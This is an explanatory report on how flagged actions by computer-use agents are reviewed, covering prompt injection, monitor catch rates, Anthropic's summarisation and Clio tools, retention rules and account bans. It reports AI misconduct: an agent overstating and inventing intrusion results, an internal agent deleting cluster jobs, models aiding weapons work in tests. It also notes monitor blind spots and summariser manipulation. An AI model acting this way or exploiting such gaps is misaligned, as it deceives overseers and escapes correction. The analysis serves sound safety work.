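# Human review of flagged actions by computer-use agents: what reviewers are shown and what they decide

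## What is flagged, who reviews it and when

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. A user might ask one to order groceries, clear out a mailbox or fill in a form. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, launched this capability in October 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. Both companies rely partly on people to catch problems. A rule or a second model flags an action, a session or an account that may need attention, and a human reviewer decides what happens next.

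### The loop, and what one click means

A computer-use agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes for Claude. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request for an action, such as a left click at a given point on the screen. The program performs the click and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or when the number of rounds reaches a limit. Only the program acts on the computer directly, so it can check every request before carrying it out.

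*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, describes the same loop formally. At time *t* the computer is in state *s*ₜ, and the agent receives a partial view of it, the observation *o*ₜ. From that observation and the user's instruction *i*, the agent draws an action, *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *i*), where π is its policy for choosing actions. The sequence of observations and actions is the trajectory. The trace that a reviewer reads is a record of the trajectory, sometimes with the agent's plan and stated reasons added. The observation can leave out much of the computer's state. A screenshot may show only the foreground application while many other processes run, and most of the surveyed systems take screenshots only after an action, so they can miss an email that arrives in between. A reviewer who has only the trace misses the same information.

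Current agents also bundle their actions. Claude, for example, can return a click, a line of typing and a screenshot request in a single reply. The record then shows where Claude clicked and what it typed, but the only new screenshot may come after both. Because one bundle can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place that check before each action in the bundle. If a developer asks for approval only once per reply, that approval may cover several actions.

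A request to click consists of a type of action and a pair of coordinates, which on their own reveal little about what the click will do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, contrasts this with a call to a programming interface, which names the operation and its arguments. The effect of a click depends on the window layout, the timing, which field has the focus, and application state that the screen does not show. For example, a click that would have pressed "Cancel" can press "Delete" if a dialogue box has shifted.

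*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, an account of Anthropic's own monitoring by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. It is impossible to tell which from a single screenshot, so a reviewer would need to see many of the user's interactions together.

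### Two reasons for a flag

The click farm is a case of misuse, in which the agent carries out a user's harmful request. Other flags concern an agent that departs from the user's wishes, either through its own mistake or because of a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with Operator, makes similar distinctions, with separate safeguards for harmful users, model errors and hostile websites.

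Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the Operator model on 100 prompts that resembled likely tasks and found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The model is long out of date and the sample was small, but the errors fairly illustrate what user review is meant to catch, which is ordinary mistakes that users would recognise at once if they had the chance to look.

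Who can review an action depends largely on whether the risk is misuse or departure. Users can be expected to stop a misdirected email, but not a fraud they are committing themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a successor to Operator, mostly follows this division. OpenAI lists user confirmations as a safeguard against injections and mistakes, but not against harmful requests, for which it relies on training the model to refuse and on enforcing its usage policies. It lists "watch mode", a feature that makes the user stay and supervise, under all three headings, though this seems to do little against a user who intends the harm except require them to be present.

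A reviewer can't always tell from an agent's actions alone whether the user is misusing the agent or a web page has hijacked it. If an agent starts sending the same message to hundreds of strangers, the user may be a spammer, or the user may have asked for something else before a web page hijacked the agent. The reviewer could tell which only by checking the user's original instruction and the pages the agent read.

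Some flags never reach a person. Anthropic runs classifiers, small models that sort content into categories, over the screenshots that come back to Claude. When a classifier detects a possible prompt injection, it steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't suit every use, such as those with no human in the loop, and lets developers opt out. OpenAI's *Computer use*, the equivalent guide for its models, recommends escalation in the strict sense, where an automated check passes the decision to a person. It says the agent should stop, tell the user what looks suspicious and ask how to proceed.

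### Reviewers, moments and decisions

Three kinds of people review flags: the user who gave the task, a supervisor chosen by an organisation to oversee its agents, and safety staff at the provider, the company that runs the model and can restrict or close accounts. In a small business, the user and the supervisor may be the same person. People affected by an action, such as the recipient of a wrong email, belong to none of these groups. Zhu and Cai therefore treat them separately and argue that they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

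Review can happen before an action, during the task or afterwards. The table lists the decisions each reviewer can usually make, but actual products offer only some of them.

| Reviewer | Before the action | During the task | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approve, deny or correct the proposed step, or carry it out personally | Watch, pause, redirect or take over | Check the result, undo what is reversible, report the problem |
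| Organisation's supervisor | Approve or change a plan; limit the sites and actions open to the agent | Pause the agent or withdraw its credentials | Read the trace, restore a safe state, investigate, tighten permissions |
| Provider's safety staff | Set general rules, such as refusals and blocked websites; seldom see a single action | Leave most pauses to automated monitors | Confirm or dismiss the flag, warn or ban the user, revise the monitors |

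Only a decision made before the action can prevent irreversible harm. Zhu and Cai point out that if an agent asks after it has committed an irreversible act, the person has been notified but has exercised no control. The wording on the screen may be the same whether the agent asks before or after the act.

OpenAI advises developers to halt the agent and ask for confirmation immediately before a risky step, rather than at the start of a task, when the user knows least about what will happen. It counts typing private data into a web form as sending it, presumably because a page can read a field before anyone presses "Submit", so the agent should ask permission before typing the data. OpenAI considers a prompt too weak for a few steps, such as the last step of a password change, which the user should complete personally.

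What reviewers miss depends on when they review. Someone who approves a plan ("renew the subscription") cannot catch a wrong value that the agent enters later, while someone who sees every step may overlook the one that matters among hundreds. Watch mode pauses the agent when the user goes idle or leaves the page, which keeps a person present during the task, but it cannot detect whether they are paying attention.

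The supervisor and the provider do not work from the same record. With Claude's computer-use tool, the developer's own systems store a session's screenshots, keystrokes and files, while Anthropic processes the screenshots and action requests and keeps them only under its general retention rules. The supervisor can therefore have a fuller record than the provider, but only if someone has set it up. Anthropic recommends logging every action. It also notes that the models that support its current tool omit their reasoning text by default, so a developer who wants reviewers to see a summary of the reasoning has to switch it on.

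### Catch rate and false alarms

Catch rate and false alarms measure how well review works. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a human or automated reviewer blocks. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless action. When a monitor only flags actions and a person decides whether to block them, the overall catch rate depends on both.

Suppose that an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the rest, and every flagged action waits for a decision. The reviewer then receives

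10 × 0.90 + 9,990 × 0.01 = 9 + 99.9 ≈ 109 flags.

Nine of the 109 flagged actions are dangerous, about one in twelve. If the reviewer recognises half of those nine, the organisation stops 4 or 5 of the 10 dangerous actions, a catch rate of 45%. The monitor misses one of the rest, and the reviewer sees the other four or five but lets them through.

The 1% is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. Of the flagged actions the reviewer sees, 92% are harmless, because dangerous actions are rare. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same monitor would produce about 100 false alarms for every real flag.

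The example also suggests that improving the reviewer's accuracy would help more than improving the monitor's detection rate. A perfect monitor, with the same reviewer, would raise the number stopped from 4.5 to 5. A reviewer who recognised 90% of the real flags, with the same monitor, would raise it to about 8. Cutting false alarms tenfold would leave roughly 19 flags, nearly half of them real. This would not change the calculated number stopped, but it would probably help the reviewer, who could spend more time on each flag. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's 50% recognition rate is fixed, but in practice it will vary with the workload and the evidence on the screen. An injection written to look like a routine request may deceive the reviewer as readily as the agent.

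OpenAI's published figures for Operator allow a rough comparison with the example. Operator's injection monitor paused the agent when something suspicious appeared on the screen. OpenAI tested it on 77 attacks from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a system. The monitor missed one, a borderline case that Operator itself did not fall for. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. Both rates are better than those in the example. Applied to 10,000 screens with 10 attacks among them, they would give about 43 flags, of which 10 would be real. About three in four flags would therefore be false, although OpenAI reports a precision of 90% (the share of flags that are correct) on its test set. The difference comes from how common attacks are in each set of screens. The 99% detection rate is also unlikely to hold for attacks that nobody has seen before. After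 new discoveries in one red-teaming session, OpenAI had to update the monitor to raise its detection rate from 79%.

### Older findings on people who supervise machines

The assumption that a person recognises half of the real flags is invented for the example, but the concern behind it is old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial process control and argued that automation may expand the human operator's problems instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then faces rare, hard cases after losing the daily practice needed to handle them. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer has the job because it decides faster or weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. *The ironies of automation... still going strong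 at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to identify where the ironies persisted.

Flag review fits the pattern fairly well. Rules and monitors let routine actions through, and the reviewer gets the ambiguous ones. A reviewer who never watches an agent do ordinary work has little sense of what that work looks like, and noticing an odd step depends largely on knowing this.

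Research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals, supports the same conclusion. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour. Later experiments on visual search found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they are for a reviewer when eleven flags in twelve are false. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers one permission prompt after another, is a related problem that has now been measured in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The number of flags a person can handle in a day is a separate limit.

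Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it, is a different failing, and even a fully alert person can show it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with an automated aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce than participants without one, and they often followed its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. Similar errors can occur in flag review. People may assume that an action without a flag is safe, and Zhu and Cai warn that they may rubber-stamp a recommendation because the agent framed it confidently.

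These laboratory tasks were simpler than reading an agent's trace. Anyone who sees a double step on a dial will recognize it, but a reviewer can look at a dangerous action and judge it harmless. The older experiments give good reason to expect misses, but they cannot supply the number that the worked example had to assume.

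## Anthropic's summaries for staff who review flagged computer use

When Anthropic launched computer use, its safety staff needed a way to decide what to read, because a busy account can produce thousands of clicks and screenshots and nobody yet knew how people would misuse the new capability. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described the company's method, which they call hierarchical summarisation. A model writes a short summary of each interaction, then combines the summaries into a description of what an account has been doing. Staff read the descriptions that look worrying.

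The summaries supplemented older safeguards. For harms that Anthropic expected, such as automatically creating social media accounts, the company gave Claude standing instructions and ran classifiers on incoming prompts. The summaries were meant to catch harmful patterns of use and harms the company had not expected.

### Why scoring single actions misses a click farm

Monitoring systems usually score each interaction and then combine the scores for each account, for example as the share of interactions that broke the rules. This works for a user who asks for malware, because at least one request is harmful on its own, but it can miss a click farm, where no single click is harmful.

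Suppose a classifier gives every ordinary click a 2% chance of being harmful. An account that clicks 400 advertisements averages 2%, and so does an account that tests 400 buttons on its owner's shopping site. Collecting more clicks doesn't help distinguish them, because the score doesn't record whose site it was, what the button did, or whether anyone read the page afterwards. A written summary can include some of these details. If 400 summaries all describe opening a page, clicking the advertisement and closing the page, anyone who reads them will see the pattern, and a model can detect it too.

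Classifiers also tend to detect only the harms their developers trained them to find. Staff could search the unflagged traffic for other harms, but Sumers and colleagues considered this impractical at Anthropic's scale and a potential invasion of privacy.

### From screenshots to a usage report

The first stage summarises one interaction, meaning the entire prompt and Claude's reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (small units of text, often parts of words) and can include images. The summary is a few hundred tokens of text in a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome, and metadata such as the languages used. The outcome matters a great deal for computer use, since asking Claude to post an advertisement is different from the advertisement going live.

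In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. The original interactions would not fit, because a single long one can fill most of a model's context window. Three hundred summaries of 300 tokens each total only 90,000 tokens. The model then writes a usage report that breaks down the account's activity by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

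The summariser's instructions also define tiers of harm and give examples of behaviour for each. The model assigns a tier along with its summary, and the tier determines which usage reports a person reads. An invented example shows what a click farm might look like at each stage.

| Record | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Original interaction | A screenshot of a news page, a click at a point on it, a screenshot of an advertiser's page |
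| Interaction summary | The user asked Claude to open a page and click the advertisement. The click worked. Language: English. |
| Usage report | Nearly all 400 interactions click advertisements, on 35 sites, and none goes on to read or buy anything. Possible advertising fraud. See interactions 12, 88 and 301. |
| Harm tier | High enough to send the usage report to a person |

Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make attacks on it harder. The summariser reads text that the user wrote, so a fraudster could add a line claiming the work is authorised testing and hope the summary repeats it.

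### A harm that was not on the list

Anthropic instructs the summariser to flag clearly harmful use even if it is not on the list of harms. In one example from Sumers and colleagues, the system flagged attempts to buy components and precursors for explosives, which the written specification did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on spam and fraud would have had no category for these attempts.

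This is a single example, and probably an easy one. Sumers and colleagues also write that the most harmful behaviour they had seen, excluding known red-teamers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Trying to buy ingredients for a bomb seems worse than that, so the attempted purchases presumably came from red-teamers. Explosives are also an easy danger for a model to detect if it can identify what the chemicals are for. A new kind of fraud that resembles ordinary office work would be a much harder test.

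### What the reviewer reads, and in what order

The reviewer starts with the usage report. If they agree that it points to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cites and then a random sample of the account's prompts. If this confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The citations let a reviewer check quickly that the evidence exists. But the model that wrote the usage report also chose the citations, and it may have chosen ones that fit its conclusion. For example, a usage report might describe an account as mainly posting spam and cite five spam posts. If those five are the only spam among the account's 400 interactions, the citations will still appear to confirm the report. A random sample of 20 interactions would most likely contain no spam, and the reviewer would realise that "mainly" was wrong. The sample also offers some protection against automation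 bias, because it shows the reviewer material the model did not select.

A random sample is much less likely to catch rare harms. If two of the 400 interactions are serious, a random sample of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including either one, so the reviewer depends on the model to cite them. Anthropic has not said how large its samples are.

The sample of prompts also comes after the usage report, so a reviewer who finds the report harmless has no reason, under this procedure, to read the prompts. The procedure can therefore correct a report that exaggerates, but it does little to catch omissions. Reading a few random prompts first would give the reviewer an independent impression, but it would take more time and expose more of users' private material.

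### What the validation measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which does the reviewing, compared interaction summaries with the original prompts and replies from internal red-teaming and real use. They judged whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete, meaning it captured everything important. They could answer "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", with "Mostly" allowing for minor deficiencies.

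The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide on harm and 98% complete enough, counting "Mostly" as a pass. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the October 2024 model with which Anthropic launched computer use, wrote the summaries, so at launch the same model was operating computers and describing its own work to reviewers. If it misunderstood a page while acting, it might misunderstand it again while summarising, though Sumers and colleagues report no test of this.

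The figures are good but support only a modest claim. Sumers and colleagues do not say how many summaries the team rated or how often two raters agreed. They also chose a "diversified" sample, so the 96% may not hold for ordinary traffic, and the raters were assessing their own team's tool.

How much the remaining 4% matters depends on whether the errors share a cause. In a usage report built from 300 summaries, about 12 would fall short on accuracy. Scattered errors would leave the overall pattern intact, but errors with a common cause, such as repeating whatever purpose the user states, would cluster in summaries of users who lie. Every summary of a click farm might then describe it as interface testing, and the usage report would contain the same mistake.

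Both percentages concern the first stage. Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figures for usage reports, which are harder to grade because they draw broader inferences. They say only that the reports proved highly reliable in practice. They also checked the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements and adjusted the summariser's instructions to improve the results. They measured precision and recall (the share of harmful cases that the system flags) for this check but published neither figure.

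Recall is the more important omission, and it is difficult to measure. Suppose 20 accounts are harmful and the system flags ten accounts, nine of them correctly. Reviewers will find a precision of 90%, but the other 11 harmful accounts will not appear in their queue. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. If only patients who test positive get a definitive examination, the test seems to miss almost nobody. To estimate the misses, Anthropic would need judgements on unflagged accounts, which it was trying to avoid reading. Without such an estimate, outsiders cannot work out what share of harmful accounts the whole process catches.

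### Clio looks across accounts

Anthropic already had another tool for finding patterns, *Clio*, which groups conversations from many users by meaning (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation. Clio then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters. Finally, a model gives each cluster a title and description for an analyst to browse.

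The two systems suit different kinds of misuse. Hierarchical summarisation examines one user in depth, while Clio looks across many. If a click farm spread its work over 500 accounts, each account's usage report might look unremarkable, but Clio could group them. In one real case, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were acting together and removed them. Clio would not help staff find a lone buyer of explosive precursors. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is of no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

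Anthropic used both systems on computer use. After the launch, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer, and staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against accounts. Anthropic does not automatically penalize users based on Clio's clusters alone, since a cluster can include innocent users.

Clio also suggests a partial solution to the recall problem. Tamkin and colleagues took a random sample of ordinary Claude conversations, had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was, and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The ratings and flags broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in one cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons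 & Dragons characters.

This can reveal missed cases without a person reading all the unflagged traffic. But Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so a harm that both the model and the classifiers miss would go undetected. The test also covered chats, not computer use.

### Who may read the summaries

Summaries reduce how much raw material staff have to read, but they are not anonymous. Anthropic applies the same access restrictions to them as to the original prompts and replies. This seems right, because a usage report describes a person's habits and can reveal more about them than any one prompt.

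When Clio is used for general research, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output despite such protections. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off both protections and can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see those results.

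Monitoring an account over time also requires the provider to keep the data. Anthropic had agreements with some business customers to store nothing. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models, with exceptions for some of these customers. Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as one that tries hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. The log guards against staff browsing out of curiosity, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer judged the case correctly.

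Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the company announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems check it for serious misuse and stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic still sees a use for human reviewers, who can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but says many customers wanted those reviewers to be their own employees.

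A bank's security team can find out whether a strange transfer was authorised far more easily than Anthropic can, but the bank has to find the staff to do it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Review by the customer looks weaker when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, since its own employees would decide what to do about the flag. They would presumably also see only their own organisation's traffic, so they could not recognise a pattern that spans several customers.

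### What has changed since 2025

By August 2025, Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful cyber activity, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The company gave automated influence operations as an example of behaviour that might break its rules only in aggregate. The document contains no new accuracy figures.

Evidence about misuse has become more worrying since February 2025, when Sumers and colleagues reported that Claude regularly refused harmful computer-use tasks and that the worst real misuse they knew of was marketplace spam. A year later, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some computer-use tests, and that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, among other crimes. Monitoring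 becomes more important if a model refuses less reliably.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage and extortion in which AI agents did much of the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such misuse is. In one case, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An account-level summary would have mixed the attacker's activity with the legitimate owner's, and a reviewer would have had to separate the two before deciding who was responsible.

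Anthropic uses a related system to monitor its own internal use of Claude. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document, the monitors check all the extended reasoning from common agent programs and 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers to read.

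Fifty a week is few enough for careful reading. But if the monitors sample each request independently at 0.2%, an incident that takes ten requests has only about a 2% chance of having any of them checked. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in this thinly sampled traffic. In another case, an agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on an internal cluster, and staff learned of it from the deletion itself.

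A larger gap concerned people hired by outside companies to give feedback on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording flags, so nothing from this traffic reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate testing, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse.

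## What providers do to an account after misuse is confirmed

The providers' policies include several measures besides the warnings and bans that Sumers and colleagues mention. Automated systems apply some of these additional measures before anyone looks at the account.

### From dismissal to referral

Sometimes the provider takes no action. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence and ChatGPT, trained reviewers can dismiss a flagged case as low risk, send it for more detailed review or decide that the user has broken the rules.

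A provider can also leave an account open but restrict it. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may block a reply when a detection model flags the content as harmful. If a user repeatedly breaks the rules, Anthropic can make detection more sensitive for that user, then relax it after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes another restriction, which the company tried in early 2026. When monitors detected suspicious activity in the coding agent Codex, OpenAI rerouted the requests to a model with weaker hacking skills. The user could keep working, and the logs showed which model had replied.

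OpenAI now uses temporary suspensions for its strongest cyber models, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, its guidance for developers. Requests return an error, and a customer who wants access back before seven days have passed must contact support. If the developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may cut off the developer's whole organisation. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, its warnings to developers also cover a whole account. A company that runs a computer-use agent for thousands of customers could therefore receive a warning, or lose access, because a few of them misused it.

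A ban ends access altogether, except that Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete the account or export their data. The type of violation may limit what they can export. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. When OpenAI chooses a penalty, it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). It gives no fixed number of violations that leads to a ban.

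Most of these measures involve only the provider and the user. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. After a cyberattack, the provider may also need to tell the victims, who may not know that anyone has broken into their systems.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic used several of these measures together against a campaign that ran largely through Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

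Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

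Anthropic could have waited to ban any accounts until it had found them all. Operators learn from a ban that the provider has noticed them, and they may move to accounts it has not yet linked to them, or to another company's model. Watching for longer might reveal more accounts and more victims, but the delay harms the victims. At its peak the operation made several requests per second, and even at two per second, another hour would have allowed 7,200 requests.

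A provider that has kept an account's past traffic has less reason to delay a ban, because investigators can close the account and still search the traffic for victims and related accounts. By waiting, they would learn only what the group did next. Banning accounts one by one during the investigation therefore seems reasonable. It is hard to say more, because Anthropic gives no dates for individual bans and does not say whether it deliberately left any account open or how long the campaign had run before it noticed.

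A ban also does not remove access that attackers already have to a victim's network. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed such access to other teams, who might not need Claude to use it. Only the victims could revoke that access, so notifying them was arguably as urgent as banning the accounts.

Investigators could not rely on the agent's own account of its success when deciding whom to tell. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work, so a reviewer who believed every claim in the trace would have counted too many break-ins.

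### A 2026 case that resembled security research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported another espionage operation, by a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha. Two of its members were undergraduates at a computing school. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. The group ran many Claude agents in parallel, and some of the work continued while its members were away. It targeted about 50 organisations and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

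Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to find and ban related activity. The monitoring may help Anthropic recognise the group if it returns under other names, which partly makes up for what a provider loses by banning quickly.

Much of the group's work would have looked legitimate on its own. Its members searched security products for unknown flaws and tested what they found in their own lab, which security companies pay people to do. A reviewer who saw only those sessions could reasonably have dismissed the flag, but the stolen records are much harder to explain innocently.

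### Judging intent from clicks and commands

OpenAI reviewers assessing a possible threat of violence can read what the person wrote before and after it. An agent's record may contain one short instruction followed by hundreds of commands. The reviewer can see from the commands what the agent did, but has to work out why the user wanted it done and whether the owner of the target system had agreed.

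The user's stated purpose is weak evidence. The operators in the 2025 campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection.

The user's actions after a successful break-in are usually more informative. An authorised tester generally has an agreed list of systems to test and needs only enough data to prove that a flaw exists. Someone who copies an entire customer database, or moves on to a company outside the agreement, is much harder to excuse. Even then, the reviewer needs to know what the agreement covered, and the agreement is probably in the tester's email. The reviewer could ask the user for it. Asking the target would be a stronger check but would disclose a customer's business to another company.

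A user's response to an objection can also reveal intent. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, someone producing pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic used Claude to score staff articles, partly on their politics. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the user kept it under a neutral name, which is difficult to explain as a misunderstanding.

A genuine professional record does not prove that a user's work is legitimate either. One attacker in the same report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (payments for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. This person could perhaps have given a reviewer proof of legitimate work if asked.

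The account holder may also be innocent, as when an attacker uses a stolen access key. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Banning the keys' owners would have punished the victims of theft. Cancelling a stolen key and telling its owner stops the same activity with much less harm.

### Wrongful bans and harmful accounts left open

Both providers admit that their systems make mistakes. OpenAI warns that its cyber safeguards may flag legitimate research or defensive work, because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Even a seven-day suspension could take up most of a security tester's short contract.

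Providers can reduce this risk by checking people in advance. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers security professionals a way to continue work that the monitors might otherwise interrupt, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a Cyber Verification Program. Sumers and colleagues could recognise known red-teamers in their monitoring results, and advance checks give reviewers similar information about strangers. However, these checks do not show that a particular target has agreed to a test. OpenAI tells developers that its approval does not set the scope of their work, and advises them to compare each sensitive action with the agreed scope before the agent carries it out, pausing for human approval if it is unclear whether the action is covered. The developer can usually judge this better than OpenAI because it is more likely to have the contract.

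A narrower penalty also does less harm when it is applied by mistake. In early 2026 OpenAI planned to move most of its cyber checks from whole accounts to individual requests. A researcher whose request looked suspicious would then lose one reply instead of access to the model.

Accounts can be wrongly banned without a reviewer misjudging them. In *Account Deactivated*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a support employee confirmed that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts. Users in the thread complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, an employee told a user that their ban came a day before a mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. These threads confirm the fault, but they do not show how many people it affected or whether any particular user deserved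 a ban.

If a provider leaves a harmful account open, the people harmed are usually outsiders who do not know the account exists and have no decision to appeal. Anthropic learned of the radio operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers who had been investigating the network. Such reports can expose accounts that a provider's own monitors miss, but only if someone notices the effects and traces them to the model.

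### What the ban figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The last column is calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
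|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These counts cover all of Anthropic's products, not just agents. They also include bans for reasons other than harmful use, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. Anthropic does not explain the nearly eightfold rise in the latest period. The August 2025 edition mentioned only usage policy violations, while the January 2026 edition added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. This change may affect comparisons with the oldest figures, but it came before the large increase.

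Serious agent misuse probably accounts for a very small share of account bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025. The 832 may not include every such ban, but even ten times as many would be well under 1% of the 2025 total.

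The latest figure amounts to about 63,000 bans a day. People probably could not read a usage report and a sample of prompts for each one, so automated systems presumably make most of these decisions. Anthropic does not publish the share that a person reviews.

The rise in the share of appeals that succeeded, from 3.3% to 10.6%, may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it corrected more of them. Neither percentage is an error rate for bans. If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months, or 0.4% of those it banned. If the people who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. That figure is probably much too high, since someone who opens accounts in bulk has little reason to contest each ban, but the published counts don't rule it out. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

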